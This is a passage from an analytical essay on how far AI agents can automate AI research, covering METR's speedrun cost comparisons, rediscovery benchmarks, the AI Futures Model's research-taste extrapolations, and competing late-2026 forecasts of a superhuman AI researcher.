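METR (2026) has since tested newer models, starting them from a March 2026 record and asking for further improvements. It estimated, mainly from interviews with two prolific contributors, that each 1% gain takes a person about 16 hours, or very roughly $2,500. It then looked for each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and people would do equally well. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had a horizon of zero, since their apparent gains were noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but even though METR spent over $10,000 on these attempts, no agent's horizon was above about $3,000.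 The better agents therefore beat people on a small budget and lost to them on a large one, as Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model predicts.

Having a model rediscover a published finding proves little if the finding was in its training data. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which sets agents this task, checked for the problem by comparing their performance on papers from before and after each model's knowledge cut-off, the date at which its training data stop. o4-mini and GPT-5 showed no consistent advantage on the older papers. This is mildly reassuring, but the samples were small and the cut-off dates approximate.

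Researchers have tried several ways to hide the answer:

- *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) trains a model to forget a famous algorithm while keeping its other abilities, then asks it to reinvent the algorithm with different amounts of help. Some traces probably survive in everything else the model has read.
- *Reconstruction* (2026) shows a model only the earlier papers that an article cites, with identifying details removed, and tests whether it proposes the article's idea. Choosing those papers was part of the original discovery, so the list is itself a hint.
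- *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) has six agents work on questions from three leading conference papers whose findings they haven't been given. The agents still start with a question that somebody else knew was worth asking.

A model trained only on old text would be a cleaner subject. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained one with 13 billion parameters on text written before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). A lab could do the same with text from before June 2017, give the model a recurrent translation system and eight chips, and see whether it ever removes the recurrence. A failure would be hard to interpret, because a model trained on so much less text would also be weaker than today's. The nearest modern equivalent is InnovationEval. Owen reports that agents in that test got at most 15% of the gain from a method they had never seen.

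### Why the human record may mislead

Researchers' time was scarce for most of this history. Krizhevsky spent a year on one network, and a team that could try only a few ideas had to choose them carefully. A lab with thousands of AI agents can try far more ideas, but those agents all share the same chips.

If the lab has a million GPU-hours for experiments, people might test 100 ideas with 10,000 GPU-hours each, while agents might test 10,000 ideas with 100 each. A hundred GPU-hours is over three times what the transformer paper would need on today's chips, so the agents could find many more ideas that show their value in small experiments. But the largest of the fixed-compute runs behind the Chinchilla correction would each take about 2,100 GPU-hours on the same chips. Agents that limited each test to 100 GPU-hours would miss such results, and would probably discard any method that does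 badly until the model is large.

In most of METR's speedrun attempts, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost. METR thinks its set-up was wasteful, but cheaper agents would raise that share. A discovery may also be of no use until a lab has more chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms improve a model only up to a limit set by its training compute. Past that limit, even a much better algorithm wouldn't help until the lab could afford a larger training run.

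The compute shortage could also change which ideas people and agents look for. Barnett expects researchers facing it to run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and favour innovations that need little testing. Faster code and better filters are innovations of this kind, and agents can already work on both. Much of the agents' progress could come from changes that human researchers would have considered too minor to spend a week on.

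## Which task do researchers and forecasters expect to fall last?

In early 2024, AI models could suggest code but rarely finish a project. Researchers already expected AI to automate engineering first. Two years of results show which of their other expectations were right.

### What researchers expected in 2024

In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers how AI would change their work over the next five years. All of them expected the biggest change in coding and debugging, which took far more of their time than forming hypotheses. Two thought that by 2029 agents would run experiments from plain descriptions, while two others expected only modest help. One researcher called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper limit.

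Six of the eight doubted that AI would soon be able to do two sample tasks: adding a new kind of attention to existing code and fixing a timing error in code for graphics chips. The optimists were right, though about three years early, since agents now run experiments from descriptions.

The researchers named five obstacles to automating the rest: reliability, open-ended planning, reasoning over long contexts, deep reasoning and novelty. Deep reasoning has turned out to be less of an obstacle than they thought. One researcher thought AI was far from designing good chip code, but AI has since improved such code at several companies. Agents now work for days on one project, although they still lose track of instructions.

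Agents' reliability is still a problem. One researcher asked what to conclude if an agent reports that a new design failed, since the design might be bad or the agent might have made a mistake. Two years later, Fable 5.1 gave up on self-distillation after several disappointing experiments, even though the method works.

As an example of open-ended planning, a researcher imagined telling an agent that a model scored 75% and had to reach 80%, and leaving the agent to work out how. TasteVal sets agents much the same kind of task, and the best of them now beat the experts. Choosing which score to raise still looks difficult, even though finding a way to raise it looked like the difficult part in 2024.

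On the subject of novelty, the same researcher mentioned training methods that fail in small models but work in large ones. No public test has shown an AI system discovering such a method.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews from March 2024 that assumed AI research was already fully automated, the point where Owen's interviews stopped. Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, asked five current or former researchers at leading companies to imagine each employee replaced by 30 AI copies that thought 30 times as fast. This would multiply research labour by 900, while compute kept growing at its usual rate.

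The researchers guessed that progress would be only 2 to 20 times faster, because experiments would still take time to run. In the production function with equal weights on labour and compute, those guesses correspond to elasticities of substitution between 0.5 and about 0.93, so even the highest guess implies that labour and compute are complements.

They disagreed about how much it would help to improve experimental taste. One argued that many people already choose experiments very well and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do. Another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, and that AI might pick more of those. TasteVal supports the second view, at least for small experiments, because Opus 5.5 needed less than half the compute of the expert baseline. But Forethought found its five researchers through its own contacts and thinks they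 best represent people who expect fairly fast progress.

### Coding first, then taste

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, has built this order into a mathematical model called the AI Futures Model. In it, AI automates coding first, and the pace of progress then depends on how quickly AI acquires research taste.

The coding stage ends with the Automated Coder, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* as the point at which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They used to forecast its arrival from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, but nobody knows what task length would indicate an Automated Coder. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers.

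To do this, they subtract 1 from the speed-up and estimate how often the remainder doubles. If engineers now work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the remainder is 0.5. Three doublings would make it 4, for a speed-up of 5. The forecast depends on the doubling time and on the speed-up an Automated Coder would give.

Once agents do the coding, progress depends on how much a lab learns from each experiment. A model with better research taste speeds up research, which produces a model with even better taste. But each improvement is harder to find than the one before, which works against this speedup.

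The AI Futures Project uses the term "taste-only singularity" for a case in which better research taste alone makes each doubling of research speed take less time than the last. If successive doublings took 12, 8 and 5 months, for example, research would accelerate faster and faster, but if they took 12, 16 and 21 months, the acceleration would fade.

### Adding TasteVal's trend to the model

Forecasters had to guess how quickly AI's taste would improve until TasteVal measured it. Jaffe and Sherburn compared their compute multipliers with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since GPT-5.2, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the index, compared with every 15.7 points before. In the AI Futures Model, they replaced the rate used by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project with this new one and ran 10,000 simulations.

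| | Kokotajlo's settings, August 2026 | With TasteVal's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Index points per doubling of taste | About 8 | 4.6 |
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. They assume the trend since December 2025 will continue, and that taste improves as fast in frontier research as in their own single-chip tasks. They also assume the parts of taste they didn't measure, such as problem selection, improve at the same rate as the part they measured.

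The assumption about problem selection matters a great deal. If experimental taste and problem selection count equally, and problem selection doesn't improve, overall taste doubles every 9.2 points. That is slower than the 8 points Kokotajlo had assumed, so the TasteVal result would be a reason to expect superintelligence later. Opus 4.8's poor papers in the shadow evaluations show how good its judgement was, but not how fast such judgement is improving.

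The measured rate is also uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, which includes Kokotajlo's figure.

Jaffe and Sherburn also added their trend to Cunningham and colleagues' model of whether AI progress can sustain itself. That model had left out research taste, and its estimate of AI's effect on research was too low for progress to sustain itself. Their trend, a doubling every 4.6 points, makes each unit of experimental compute about 15% more productive per point. With that gain included, progress in the model sustains itself over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the return to better researchers, provided AI directs every experiment and no money goes to human researchers.

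If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether AI can take over the last human tasks, even when its experimental taste is excellent.

### The forecasts of November 2026

Forecasts of when AI will take over these tasks have changed quickly. In August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* concluded that full automation of AI research before 2028 would most likely require a trend-breaking breakthrough. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reports that Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 at the start of 2026 to mid-2028 by April.

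A much larger change followed METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used the report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, this had less than a 4% chance of happening by November under even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's.

Their main forecast is for a Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. This is close to full automation, though a company that prefers AI to people might still do better with both. All of the forecasters now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They used several methods:

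| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extrapolating research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating staff's reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolating Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolating the rising effect of each index point on research | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

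The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Several rely on data from Anthropic, and Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as their biggest source. The February date comes from runs that were very unlikely under the model, so it depends on the model being right about those unusual cases after being wrong about the likely ones. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted date moved later.

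The 1.7 figure is disputed. It uses METR's tentative estimate that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI. If only 44% did, as in Tadepalli's calculation with experimental compute, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4.

Another objection is that agents do much worse on real work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the length of tasks that agents complete inside OpenAI and Google, at 80% success, to the length extrapolated from METR's benchmark results. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a good reason to distrust forecasts that treat benchmark tasks as ordinary work, but it is a weaker objection to the November forecast, because Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on how fast research was going.

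### Do the last tasks need to be automated?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind in large part because of AI's progress in mathematics.

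Patel accepts that AI has mostly solved well-defined problems and has shown little ability to ask profound questions. But AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, without that ability. Patel argues that the ability matters even less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so they value a new theory more than a long list of solved conjectures. An AI lab wants a better model and will use a training method that nobody understands.

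On this view, people could keep choosing the problems without slowing progress much. Patel also cites Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher who thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier because its parts were already known. Persistent agents that connect ideas from different fields might have found it sooner.

The comparison with mathematics leaves out how hard AI research results are to check, since a training method that does well in a small test may fail in a frontier run. Choosing the goal can also matter, as it did when OpenAI gave more weight to its loss curves than to BERT's benchmark scores.

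OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028 that can set its own research questions, which would automate at least part of problem selection. This is a goal, not a forecast, but AI companies' recent predictions have been fairly accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) had expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic, and things they predicted within six months took six to 18. However, 18 months is a short record for judging a more distant target.

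Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a much later median forecast of 2040 for full automation. In an earlier episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Erdil used "automation" to mean automating everything that people can do remotely, which is much broader than automating AI research. Part of the gap between 2040 and the AI Futures Project's 2027 may therefore exist because the two forecasts are for different events.

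But Erdil and Kokotajlo also give different odds for the same event, which is that before 2029 an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives this about a 20% chance and Kokotajlo over 50%. Erdil doubts that better AI could keep finding much more efficient ways to use a fixed stock of chips and data.

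Erdil predicts that AI will be able to beat any game on the Steam store by the end of 2027 and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Erdil has also told Epoch AI that some predictions from a 2023 debate with Kokotajlo, including one about mathematics, were too conservative.

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* gives a different reason to expect research to be automated late. Researchers also have to pursue goals independently, stay coherent over long projects and work with other people. The essay argues that once AI can do all that, it will also be able to do most other jobs. The essay's guess is that AI could do only six of 14 medical scientist tasks by reasoning alone.

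Medical science is a poor guide to AI research because medical scientists handle tissue samples and toxic materials, while AI researchers work mostly on computers. The argument from long-term coherence is stronger, and the shadow evaluations support it.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, partly agrees with Epoch AI that current models are worse at ordinary jobs than they look. Patel has argued for a year and a half that their limited ability to learn makes them less useful. But AI could still automate AI research first if its results are easier to measure than those of most jobs and companies put more effort into automating it.

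### Three facts that would change minds

Much of this disagreement is about whether problem selection and other kinds of judgement that lack a clear score improve as fast as experimental taste. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) changes the AI Futures Model to test how much this matters. The original model assumes that AI's experimental taste improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. If taste follows a bell curve, that would take an AI from the middle of the field to the top one in 740 researchers.

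The new version keeps this rate for judging which small results will hold up in large models. For judging whether a measured gain has real value, it uses only 0.5 standard deviations, enough to go from the middle to the top 31%. AI that beats top experts at nearly every task then arrives in February 2029, compared with June 2027 if both kinds of judgement improve at the faster rate. The sixfold slower rate delays the result by only 20 months because AI still speeds up everything else. But the slower rate is an assumption, and nobody has measured it.

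A lab could measure problem selection by comparing project proposals from its agents and its researchers over several generations of models. If the agents caught up as fast as they have on TasteVal, people who expect problem selection to remain a bottleneck should expect full automation sooner. TasteVal's trend implies a 4.5-fold gain in experimental taste as Epoch's index rises by its next ten points. If problem selection hardly improved over that range, the 88% chance of a taste-only singularity would look much too high.

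Forecasters also disagree about how long extra research labour can speed up progress before experimental compute limits it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the recent doubling of Anthropic's pace as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research soon, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. Davidson thinks the doubling rules out the strictest views of the compute bottleneck, but not a bottleneck that appears a little later. This overstates the evidence against the strict views, since an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between labour and compute, with equal weights, still allows a speed-up of almost 2.

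The next rise in labour should be more informative. If AI raised a lab's research labour to 30 times its original level with no extra experimental compute, progress would be 1.9 times as fast with an elasticity of 0.5 and 5.5 times as fast with an elasticity of 1. Erdil should think an intelligence explosion is more likely if progress became well over 3 times as fast. Kokotajlo should think it less likely if progress stayed about twice as fast while agents did far more of the work.

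The remaining dispute is whether AI that excels at AI research will soon excel at everything else. Kokotajlo expects faster research to remove weaknesses such as models' need for large amounts of data to learn something. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR's report provides no evidence about the step from AI research to everything else. People who expect that step to take a long time often argue that AI will need data from other fields, which AI research can't supply no matter how fast it goes.

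The order in which AI takes over jobs would be good evidence on this question. If a leading company no longer needed human researchers while most office jobs still needed people, Epoch AI's essay would be wrong about the abilities research requires. Whether Kokotajlo's view was right would then depend on how quickly those AI researchers learned the other jobs. If AI took over most office jobs while companies still needed people to direct their research, that would support the essay's claim that research is among the last jobs to be automated.
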